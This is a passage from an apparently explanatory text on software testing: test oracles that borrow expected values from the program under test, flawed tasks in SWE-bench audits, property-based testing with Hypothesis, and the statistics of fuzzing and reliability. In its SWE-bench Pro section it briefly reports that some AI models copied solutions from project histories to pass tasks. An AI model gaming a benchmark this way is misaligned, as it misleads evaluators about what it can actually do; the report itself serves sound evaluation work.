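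$$\frac{km}{ke} = \frac{m}{e}$$

Running the test on more inputs does not help, because the factor cancels on every one of them.

Canedo measured the tests by planting small artificial faults, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detected. SECTOR has hand-written tests and suites of property-based tests. Across four modules and 366 mutants, the property suites detected only 3 mutants that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests detected 64 that the property suites missed. Self-reference explains only part of the gap. In the holding-pattern module, the property suite missed 32 mutants. Canedo attributes 9 to self-reference, and 15 were in functions the suite never called.

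The more convincing evidence comes from changing the source of the expected values and measuring again. When Canedo computed the expected width from published speeds and turn rates, the holding-pattern suite detected 21 of 46 mutants, up from 13, with no added checks. The gain of eight overstates the improvement, because the same three tests caught all eight mutants, which Canedo describes as one symptom counted eight ways.

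The reverse change weakened a test. Another part of the simulator keeps an aircraft eligible for an approach for four seconds if the signal briefly drops out. The original test counted the seconds itself and detected 18 of 19 mutants. When Canedo changed it to read the simulator's timer instead, it detected 14. A reviewer could easily approve such a change because it appears to remove duplicated work. A separate test that compared the simulator with an independent model of the timer detected the same 18 mutants as the original test.

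Self-reference often does no harm. Canedo found six instances in 3 of the 12 property suites. Removing all six let the suites catch 12 more mutants, and two of the instances accounted for 11 of those. Self-reference does harm when the borrowed value determines what the test will accept and the fault changes that value in proportion to the measurement.

Monitoring can go wrong in the same way. When two aircraft are about to collide, SECTOR should direct one to climb and the other to descend. A later step in the program overrode these instructions for aircraft on final approach, so when both aircraft were on approach, both received an order to climb. The log recorded the instructions from before the override, so all 147 recorded activations looked correct. Canedo found the defect only by writing a test of the instructions the aircraft actually received.

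All these measurements come from one system by one author, who was responsible for the simulator, both kinds of test and the study, and worked with AI models throughout. This seriously limits the comparison between hand-written and property-based tests, which could reflect one person's habits. It matters less for the cancellation, which is simple algebra and would occur in anybody's code.

### Tests that reject correct programs

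Taking expected answers from another implementation can cause the opposite error, where a test rejects a correct answer. Suppose a program sorts people by surname and the list contains two Smiths. If the specification doesn't say which Smith comes first, both orders are right, but a test that expects one program's output will reject the other order. Staats and colleagues describe a test that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, in an application where 1.3334 is precise enough.

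The largest published examples come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that measure how well AI systems write code. In the original version, each problem is a real issue from an open-source Python project. The AI system sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and must produce a change that passes them. The project's developers wrote these tests when they resolved the issue, to check their own solution.

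OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) presented an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. OpenAI selected 138 that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Because OpenAI selected problems that were hard for o3, that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

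In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One problem, from the pylint project, was to make a tool show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported `get_annotation`, a function the developers had created but the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed before the tests started. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library sympy described one fault, but its tests covered three, because the developers had fixed all three in the same change.

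OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that one as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, and two separate reviews examined the flagged tasks:

| Reviewers of the 286 flagged tasks | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement | 200 | 27.4% |
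| Software engineers, five per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI ran both audits and has an interest in the results, because its own models compete on these benchmarks. An independent audit of the unflagged tasks would be useful, because neither audit covered them.

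The broken tasks also make high scores suspicious. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites for the 731 tasks is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, at most 482 are sound, so that system passed at least 105 broken ones. Going by the engineers' main label for each task, thin tests explain at most about 69 of those passes. The other passes, at least about 36, were on tasks with a different defect, such as a requirement that the prompt never stated. A system might infer such a requirement from the surrounding code, but it might also have seen the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

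### Where to get expected answers

A verifier who writes tests or examines a producer's tests can look for each expected answer in three places, starting with the most authoritative.

1. Look for the answer in the written specification. Published standards often contain limits, tables or worked examples. Copy these values into the tests, and don't import them from the program. Canedo's repaired test has its own copy of the official US holding speeds, so a fault in the simulator's speed table cannot alter it. The cost is that someone has to update both copies if the official speeds change.
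2. If the specification gives a rule but no answers, compute them with an independent implementation. This could be an older program, another library, or a slow version that is easy to understand. For the sort, it could be a program that repeatedly removes the smallest remaining number. Find out who wrote it, because two programs by the same person or the same AI model may share a misunderstanding. When the two programs disagree, go back to the specification, since either one could be wrong.
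3. If there is no independent implementation, calculate the answer by hand on a small input. Write it down before running the program, because it is easy to talk oneself into accepting a plausible answer that is already on the screen.

The verifier should then break the program deliberately and confirm that the tests fail. This check is better when a tool chooses the faults. Canedo had already done it for each property test, but the person who wrote the tests chose the faults, and the check did not reveal the self-reference.

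To find tests that are too strict, the verifier can ask someone who has not seen them to write a second solution from the specification alone. If a test rejects it, the verifier should look for the requirement that the solution violates. If there isn't one, either the test is too strict or the specification omits a requirement the producer should have been told about.

Hand calculation becomes impractical as inputs grow. Few people would sort a list of ten thousand numbers by hand, but a short program can still check that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input.

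## Testing general properties on generated inputs

Property-based testing runs a short checking program like this one on randomly generated inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists successors for languages from OCaml to Python and for proof systems such as Rocq. David MacIver released Hypothesis, the main Python library, in early 2015, as he recalls in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019). Most Python developers still don't use it. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 4% of respondents mentioned Hypothesis and 53% mentioned pytest, a tool for ordinary tests.

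### From a property to a small failing input

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate the method with a faulty quicksort. Quicksort takes the first number in the list as a "pivot", puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts both groups in the same way. The faulty version collects only numbers strictly smaller or strictly larger than the pivot, so it loses any second copy of the pivot. Testing it with Hypothesis takes four steps:

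1. **State the property.** The tester writes code that sorts a list and checks that the result is in order and is a rearrangement of the input.
2. **Write a generator.** Hypothesis calls generators "strategies" and supplies many of them, including one for lists of integers.
3. **Run the test.** Hypothesis generates a list, checks the property and repeats this, often hundreds or thousands of times, until a list fails or the budget runs out. Suppose it generates [12, −3, 7, 12, 40]. The function returns [−3, 7, 12, 40], which has lost a 12, so the test fails.
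4. **Shrink the failing input.** Hypothesis tries simpler versions of the list and keeps those that still fail. It might get to [12, 12], find that [12] passes, and then replace both numbers with 0. It reports [0, 0].

A programmer who sees a test fail on [0, 0] will quickly suspect that equal numbers cause the failure. That would be much harder to spot if the test failed on a list of fifty numbers.

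de Oliveira and colleagues give another example. They planted a fault in an addition function so that it subtracts whenever the first number exceeds 10,000, then tested whether *x* + *y* always equals *y* + *x*. Hypothesis reported *x* = 10,001 and *y* = 1. Neither number could be any smaller, since 10,000 doesn't trigger the fault, and adding 0 gives the same answer as subtracting it.

*Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that a producer cannot fit the program to the inputs in advance, because the library generates them at run time. A lookup table built to pass a fixed test suite would fail almost immediately, by returning the empty list for a list it had not stored.

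### Kinds of property

The two requirements for sorting are a complete specification. For most programs, a tester has to use properties that cover only part of what the program should do. The table lists the main kinds, each with a wrong program that would still pass.

| Kind of property | Example | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: something stays the same | Sorting a list does not change its length | A sort that returns its input unchanged |
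| Round trip: one operation undoes another | Decoding an encoded message returns the message | An encoder and decoder that both do nothing |
| Comparison with a reference | A new sort gives the same result as a trusted one | A sort that shares the trusted one's mistakes |
| Metamorphic relation: outputs for related inputs fit together | sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) | A sine function that always returns 0 |

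A metamorphic relation is useful when nobody knows the correct output for any particular input. For example, a tester can check whether a program's results satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x) without knowing the correct value of either side.

de Oliveira and colleagues classified 367 property-based tests from open-source Python projects. Comparison with a reference was the most common kind, at 30%, and round trips made up 14%. A comparison is only as good as the reference, and it fails for the same reason as the self-referential tests in the air traffic simulator if the reference depends on the program under test.

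### Properties that accept wrong programs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, explain how properties combine. Let *S* be the set of correct behaviours, where a behaviour is an input together with its output, and let $A_i$ be the set of behaviours that property *i* accepts. A valid property accepts everything in *S*, and perhaps some wrong behaviours too. With two valid properties,

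$$S \subseteq A_1 \cap A_2 \subseteq A_1$$

Adding a valid property can therefore rule out wrong behaviours but never right ones.

A function that always returns the empty list passes the sort test that checks only order, so the test needs a second property. Several candidates seem reasonable. The next table shows how four wrong functions handle the list [2, 1, 2], which should become [1, 2, 2].

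| Wrong function | Output | In order | Same length | Same distinct numbers | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | [] | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Counts up from 0 | [0, 1, 2] | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Faulty quicksort | [1, 2] | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Reverses the list | [2, 1, 2] | fail | pass | pass | pass |

The counting function passes if the test checks only order and length, and the faulty quicksort passes on every list if the test checks only order and the set of distinct numbers. Comparing only distinct numbers is an easy mistake to make. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) give an AI agent a list of example properties, and the one for sorting compares only the sets of distinct elements before and after. Even a test that checked order, length and distinct numbers together would accept [1, 1,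 2].

A test that checks both order and rearrangement rejects all four functions and every other wrong output, because a collection of numbers has only one ascending arrangement. A faulty sort can then pass only if the generator never produces a list that the sort gets wrong.

Few specifications are this easy to complete, so it helps to search for loopholes. Li and colleagues automated the search with two AI agents. One writes a property-based test, and the other tries to write a wrong program that passes it. If the second agent succeeds, the first has to strengthen the property. On 256 functions from four Python packages, tests that GPT-5 wrote alone detected 70.5% of the mutants, and the two-agent method raised this to 76.7%. The largest gain was with a smaller model, Qwen3, from 68.2% to 78.0%, but more than a fifth of the mutants still went undetected.

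A verifier can run the same search by hand by spending a few minutes trying to write the simplest function that would pass. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) describes a more mechanical check, which calls the real function, corrupts its output so that it violates the property, and reruns the test. For the sort, this could mean deleting one number from each result. If the test still passes, it isn't checking the intended property.

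### Generators that rarely produce the inputs that matter

A strong property cannot expose a fault on inputs that the generator never produces. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, give the example of a generator for natural numbers that in effect flips a coin. On heads it returns 0. On tails it generates another number in the same way and adds 1. The probability of getting *n* is

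$$P(n) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}$$

This generator can produce every natural number and nothing else, and earlier tools for proving generators correct can establish no more than that. But half its outputs are 0, and only about one in two billion exceeds 30.

Suppose a tester uses these numbers as list lengths to test a library sort that switches to a faster method at 17 elements. The chance that a list is long enough to trigger the switch is 2⁻¹⁷, or one in 131,072. A run of 1,000 lists would have less than a 1% chance of testing the faster method.

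The choice of numbers in a list matters as much as its length. If a generator fills a list of ten with integers drawn uniformly from all 64-bit values, the chance of any repeat is about 2 in 10¹⁸, and the faulty quicksort would in practice pass every test. If the generator draws from 0 to 9 instead, more than 99.9% of the lists contain a repeat, so the first list will almost certainly expose the fault. Hypothesis deliberately tries edge cases, and its standard generator for lists of integers exposes this fault. A tester who writes a custom generator has to think of such cases themselves.

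The simplest precaution is to generate a sample and count how many inputs have the features that matter, such as repeated numbers or more than 16 elements. This becomes impractical when a feature is very rare, because checking the generator could then take longer than testing the program. Ng and colleagues built Basalt, a Lean library for instead proving statements about a generator's probabilities, such as that a feature appears in at least a certain share of inputs. They used it on generators for Cedar, a language for writing access policies, and proved properties that Cedar's developers wanted.

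A generator can also be judged by the faults it helps to find. Keles and colleagues built Etna, a platform that compares generators this way. They pair each planted fault with a property it is known to break, so if a test misses the fault, the property is not the reason. By default, Etna gives each method of generating inputs ten attempts of up to 60 seconds at each fault, and counts the fault as found only if all ten succeed. They chose to measure faults found rather than code coverage because higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs.

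Some faults appear only on inputs that a general-purpose generator is unlikely to produce. Jing and colleagues planted 365 of these faults in 40 Python libraries. Half appeared only when several conditions held at once, and another quarter only across several function calls. An AI agent had to work out from the documentation which inputs might matter and write a generator for them. The nine models they tested, when told to use Hypothesis, found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults. These rates don't apply to ordinary faults, because Jing and colleagues had dropped or redesigned any problem that two reference models both solved completely. Still, they show that even capable agents write generators that miss documented behaviour.

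### Preconditions that discard most inputs

Many properties apply only to certain inputs. For instance, if a list is sorted, it should still be sorted after the insertion step of insertion sort adds a number. If the list is unsorted to begin with, the property holds trivially and the run tests nothing. The easiest way to handle such a precondition is to generate arbitrary lists and discard those that violate it.

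This can remove nearly all the useful inputs. Suppose the generator chooses a length from 0 to 10, each equally likely, and fills the list with different random numbers. A list of *n* different numbers has *n*! possible arrangements, of which one is in order, so it survives with probability 1/*n*!. Out of 10,000 generated lists:

- about 2,470 survive;
- about 2,420 of the survivors have three elements or fewer;
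- about nine have five elements or more.

A list of ten elements would survive about once in 40 million attempts. A report that 2,470 tests passed would be accurate, but the tests could easily have missed a fault that affected only lists of five or more elements.

The solution is to write a generator that produces only inputs satisfying the precondition. For sorted lists, it can start with a random number and produce each later element by adding a random non-negative amount to the previous one. Every list is then in order, the tester can control its length and spacing, and the generator never calls the sort under test.

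Discarding invalid inputs becomes less effective as valid inputs become rarer. Keles and colleagues report that it works well for binary search trees, which store sorted data, and that it found every fault in a standard set. It works less well for red-black trees, which must also obey rules about balance. They call it hopeless for C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so testing C compilers required a specialised tool like Csmith. A good generator for data this constrained can be a research result in itself. Programmers also struggle to generate simpler data. In 213 Stack Overflow questions about property-based testing, de Oliveira and colleagues found that generating data was the most common difficulty, at 37%.

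A verifier should therefore ask how many inputs the test discarded and what the remaining inputs looked like. Most libraries report the number of discards, though Keles and colleagues found that QuickCheck for Rust and RackCheck for Racket do not.

A generator that is too permissive produces inputs that the program isn't required to handle, and each failure on one of them is a false alarm. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) therefore instructs an AI agent to prefer a generator that stays within the expected inputs, even if it misses some of them, and calls covering 90% of them "good enough". That is reasonable for finding bugs to report, but someone deciding whether to accept a program would also want to know which inputs the generator misses.

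### Detection per test and detection in total

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and used mutants to evaluate the test suites of 40 projects. On average, each property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, an ordinary test of a small piece of code. The property-based tests found 76% of the mutants they detected within the first 20 inputs. This percentage excludes mutants that the tests never found, so it does not show that 20 inputs are enough to rule out rarer faults.

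The 50-to-1 ratio compares single tests, so a project's unit tests can still detect more mutants in total than its property-based tests. For example, a project might have 2,000 unit tests that detect one mutant each and ten property-based tests that detect 50 each. If no two tests detect the same mutant, the unit tests detect 2,000 in total and the property-based tests detect 500. At these rates, the property-based tests would detect more only if the project had fewer than 50 unit tests for each property-based test. In practice tests overlap, so the totals also depend on how often different tests detect the same mutant.

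Canedo compared whole suites on the air traffic simulator, and the hand-written ones did much better. This is compatible with Ravi and Coblenz's ratio, because a property-based test can be very productive even if its suite leaves many functions untested.

Part of the ratio also comes from what people count as one test. A programmer who replaced 50 unit tests with a single test that looped over the same 50 examples would raise the number of detections per test without detecting anything new. A property-based test also loops over its inputs, of which there are hundreds. Detections per test can still help a programmer decide what to write next, though detections per hour of work would help more. A verifier accepts or rejects a program based on the whole suite, so the total number of detections matters more, along with which faults only one style of test can find.

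Ravi and Coblenz also compared kinds of property and found that tests that looked for exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), checked whether an item was in a collection, or checked the type of a result were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds. This is surprising, because a wrong program can easily return a result of the right type. Perhaps many mutants break a function so badly that it crashes or returns the wrong kind of result. If so, the ranking may not hold for subtler faults.

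### Programs that had already passed their tests

A verifier with a passing test suite needs to know whether adding properties would change the decision. Holloway, Wang and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, studied this using programs that the AI models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for two sets of small programming problems, MBPP+ and HumanEval. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, between 2.8% and 15.3% failed at least one property written by an AI model.

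On MBPP+, between 3.6% and 7.4% of the programs that also passed the benchmark's private tests still failed a property. The rates were similar when different models wrote the properties, so the result didn't depend on models writing weaker properties for their own code.

A failure can mean that the property is wrong rather than the program. But a manual audit found that 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A property derived from the problem description can reveal the same bug in a submitted program, even though tests that take their expected answers from the faulty solution will accept it.

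### Letting an AI agent choose the properties

Maaz and colleagues ran the largest test of AI-written properties on existing software. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the main modules of 100 Python packages, including NumPy, the standard package for numerical work. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties that it could support from them, and wrote tests in Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the test or the program was at fault, and reported a bug only if it decided the fault was in the program.

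It produced 984 reports at a cost of $5,474, or $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%. They would have sent 32% of the sample to the package's maintainers. The judgements were difficult, and before discussing their differences the reviewers agreed only moderately better than chance (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

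Maaz and colleagues divide the cost per report, $5.56, by the share of sampled reports that were valid, 0.56, to get $9.93 per valid bug. They call this an upper bound because developers who know a package could aim the agent better. For the experiment itself, the figure is probably too low, because the sample came from the 80% of reports that an AI model had scored highest. If none of the other 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. Neither figure includes the time people spent sorting valid reports from false alarms, which could easily cost more than the model. Ranking the reports reduces that work considerably, since 18 of the 21 with the top score on a revised scale were valid.

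Some of the bugs were in widely used code. The Wald distribution has no negative values, but rounding errors sometimes made NumPy's function for sampling from it return negative numbers. A function from an Amazon cloud toolkit was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks could be put back together and found that they could not, because the function returned the first chunk over and over. The maintainers of both packages accepted fixes.

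The false alarms are just as informative. The agent tested whether a function that computes the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it did not. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using the Julian calendar in those cases, though they agreed that it was confusing. In another package, the agent found that a class called LookupDict did not behave like a Python dictionary, despite its name and being built on one. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. In both cases the test correctly found that the property was false, but the property was not part of the specification, and only the maintainers could settle whether it was.

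## Fuzzing, and what a run without failures shows

Fuzzing looks mainly for faults such as crashes and memory corruption. Maintainers almost always agree that these are bugs, so a tester can begin without writing down any properties. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to a 1990 paper by Miller and others. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, has helped more than 1,000 projects find and fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs.

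A verifier may also receive a fuzzing log with no failures. The log's value depends on how the fuzzer chose its inputs and which failures it could detect.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzers feed a program random data and wait for it to crash. Most current ones, including AFL++ and libFuzzer, are *coverage-guided*, which means that they record what code each input reaches and use that record to choose later inputs. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of 150 fuzzing papers, outline the method. It amounts to a loop:

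1. The tester supplies some *seeds*, which are usually valid inputs such as small image files, and a *driver*, a short piece of code that passes each input to the function under test.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and mutates it, for example by flipping a few bits or deleting a block of bytes.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which jumps the program makes from one piece of code to another.
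4. If the program made a jump that no earlier input had caused, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to its collection. Otherwise it discards it.
5. If the program failed, the fuzzer saves the input for a programmer to examine. It then returns to step 2.

Step 4 makes a large difference. Many file formats begin with a "magic number", a fixed sequence of bytes, and the program rejects any file without it. If the sequence is four bytes long, a random guess is right once in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, attempts. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte takes the program slightly further into its code, and the fuzzer keeps the input that got there. The fuzzer then needs four correct mutations in turn. If each mutation changes one of the four bytes at random, the chance of the right change is 1 in 1,024, so the fuzzer needs about 4,000 runs on average. If the program compares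 all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new code. The tester can get past this check by supplying a seed that already contains the magic number.

### Which faults a fuzzer can see

Many memory errors don't cause a crash. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let a program read memory it had no right to read. An affected server sent back an ordinary-looking reply that contained other data from its memory. A fuzzer that watched only for crashes could have triggered Heartbleed many times without reporting it.

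A *sanitizer* turns silent errors like this into visible failures. With AddressSanitizer, the compiler adds a check to each memory access, and the program stops with an error message if the access falls outside allocated memory. The checks slow every run, so testers usually switch them on for fuzzing and off for the released program.

Other faults need other detectors:

| Fault | What makes it visible |
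|---|---|
| Crash, or a run that never ends | The operating system and a time limit |
| Reading or writing outside an array | A sanitizer |
| A broken internal assumption | An assertion in the code |
| A wrong but well-formed answer | A property, or a reference program to compare with |
| A secret that leaks through the running time | A comparison of two runs |

A sanitizer does not detect a wrong but well-formed answer, such as a tax bill of €400 that should be €4,000, and it misses many security faults. Böhme points out that a fuzzer could generate an attack that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers without recognising it as an attack.

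Some faults can't be seen in any single run, even by someone who knows the right answer. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) examines a function from an Apache security library that compares a secret with a guess, one character at a time, and returns "false" at the first difference. Its answers are always correct, but a guess whose first five characters match takes longer to reject than one whose first character is wrong, so an attacker with a precise clock can work out the secret character by character. The paper's fuzzer searches for two secrets and one guess that make the number of executed instructions differ as much as possible between the two secrets.

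### The zero-failure bound

A run without failures can support a numerical claim if the tester draws the inputs independently from the same source as the inputs the program will meet in service. Suppose the program fails on a fraction *p* of those inputs. Each test then passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) also starts from this formula.

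If *p* is large, a clean run would be surprising. The tester can rule out every value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is the value for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a program passes 100 random tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3%. This is a modest result, since a program that fails on one input in fifty would still pass all 100 tests 13% of the time. Ruling out a fault that affects one input in ten thousand, with the same confidence, takes about 30,000 random inputs.

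The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above 3/*n* would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular program has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before any testing.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, so the tester needs to know the *operational profile*, or how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment and can vary considerably between users. For example, a sort that fails only on lists of more than a million elements may never fail for a school that sorts class registers, but fail every night for a bank. The bank could learn nothing about its own failure rate from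 thirty thousand tests based on the school's lists.

The bound also covers only the failures that the oracle can detect.

For the 105,823,818 executions in the lean-zip campaign, which found no memory faults in the verified code, the bound 3/*n* is about 2.8 in 100 million. This figure doesn't strictly apply, because a fuzzer makes new inputs by altering old ones, so the inputs are not independent draws. A million variants of one file may test little more than the original did. The inputs also don't resemble the files that people usually decompress, most of which are valid. The total combines sixteen fuzzers that tested different parts of the program. If each did an equal share, any one part received about 6.6 million inputs, and the bound for that part would be about 4.5 in 10 million even if the inputs had been independent.

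A low failure rate may not matter much for a program exposed to attack, because an attacker who knows one input that breaks the program can send it repeatedly, however rarely it would occur by chance. Fuzzing is useful here because it searches for such inputs, but the feedback that guides the search also makes it hard to convert the results into a failure rate.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate one failure in a billion hours

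Engineers usually state the failure rate of a continuously running program per hour. By the same argument as before, *t* hours without a failure show that the rate is below about 3/*t*.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
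| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider it excessive. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that exactly met the limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The rule excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers treat all other risks quantitatively.

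Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a program is likely to keep working after *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the tester began with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without one and an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. It needs a billion failure-free hours of testing for an even chance of running a billion more. (This is less than three billion because even odds are a weaker requirement than 95% confidence.) Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand needs less testing, but then most of the assurance comes from those reasons. In one example, where the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the tester essentially has to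 believe that the program meets the requirement before the test begins.

Faster computers have weakened part of this argument. Butler and Finelli assume that a flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second, so three billion hours amount to roughly 10¹⁴ inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that OSS-Fuzz was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day, a rate that would reach 10¹⁴ in less than two weeks. But most of those inputs went to programs that handle each one separately. A flight controller's response depends on what has happened earlier in the flight, so the tester would need realistic simulated flights and a way to judge every response. Butler and Finelli expected that judging an answer would often take longer than computing it. Testing takes less time for programs that act rarely. They calculate that if a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second,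 demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission would take about 1.3 years.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose testers fixed each fault they found. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Almost twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing each one brings only a small improvement. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester cannot simply count the previous version's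 failure-free hours towards the new one.

Separate teams can also write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a million million. In practice, the failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Majority voting helps, but to find out how much, the teams have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing as a single very reliable program would.

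The producer's record is only limited evidence that a new program is correct. Hoare argues that a test judges the programmer, which suggests counting earlier successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced *n* programs, all successful, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

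Extremely reliable programs exist. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But that record came from many copies in service, and a verifier assessing a new program has no such copies to draw on. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that such reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

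### Estimating what the fuzzer has not found

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of inputs, but a fuzzer also records what each input made the program do. In *STADS*, Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest, sorts them into species, and wants to know how much remains undiscovered. Each input is an insect, and its species is the program's behaviour, such as the path it takes through the code. If *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once among *n* inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows something new is

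$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, imagine shuffling the *n* inputs into a random order. The last input shows a new species only if no other input belongs to that species, which has probability *f*₁/*n*. If the inputs were independent draws, the next input has almost the same chance of showing a new species.

When a run has had no failures, the first failure would be something new, so *f*₁/*n* is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input fails.

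Suppose a million inputs have taken 4,000 different paths, of which 50 occurred once and 25 occurred twice. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If none of the inputs failed, the zero-failure bound is 3 in a million, which is much tighter and needs the same assumption of independence. The species estimate is therefore more useful for judging whether to continue. Böhme also estimates the number of unseen species as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice, which gives 50 more paths here. A related formula predicts that after another million inputs, the chance of a new path would fall to about 1 in 54,000.

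These formulas assume that the fuzzer's behaviour doesn't change during a run, but a coverage-guided fuzzer adapts. When it finds a rare path, it keeps that input and mutates it, and many of the mutated inputs take the same path. *f*₁, the number of paths seen only once, soon falls, even though the run may have revealed nothing about the paths not yet found. The estimate then becomes too low. In Böhme's first trials, which ran the fuzzer AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the estimates improved as the runs went on. However, Shirai and colleagues cite a later paper by Böhme and others which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk, and proposed a more realistic method.

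Spring doubts that such estimates show much about undiscovered vulnerabilities. If a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, he thinks it is unclear how many we should expect to remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring objects to applying this method to fuzzing because it can be hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because a fuzzer's results are not independent. The first problem matters less for Böhme's estimate, because a clean run has no crashes to sort and a tool can easily tell paths apart. The lack of independence is a serious problem for both methods.

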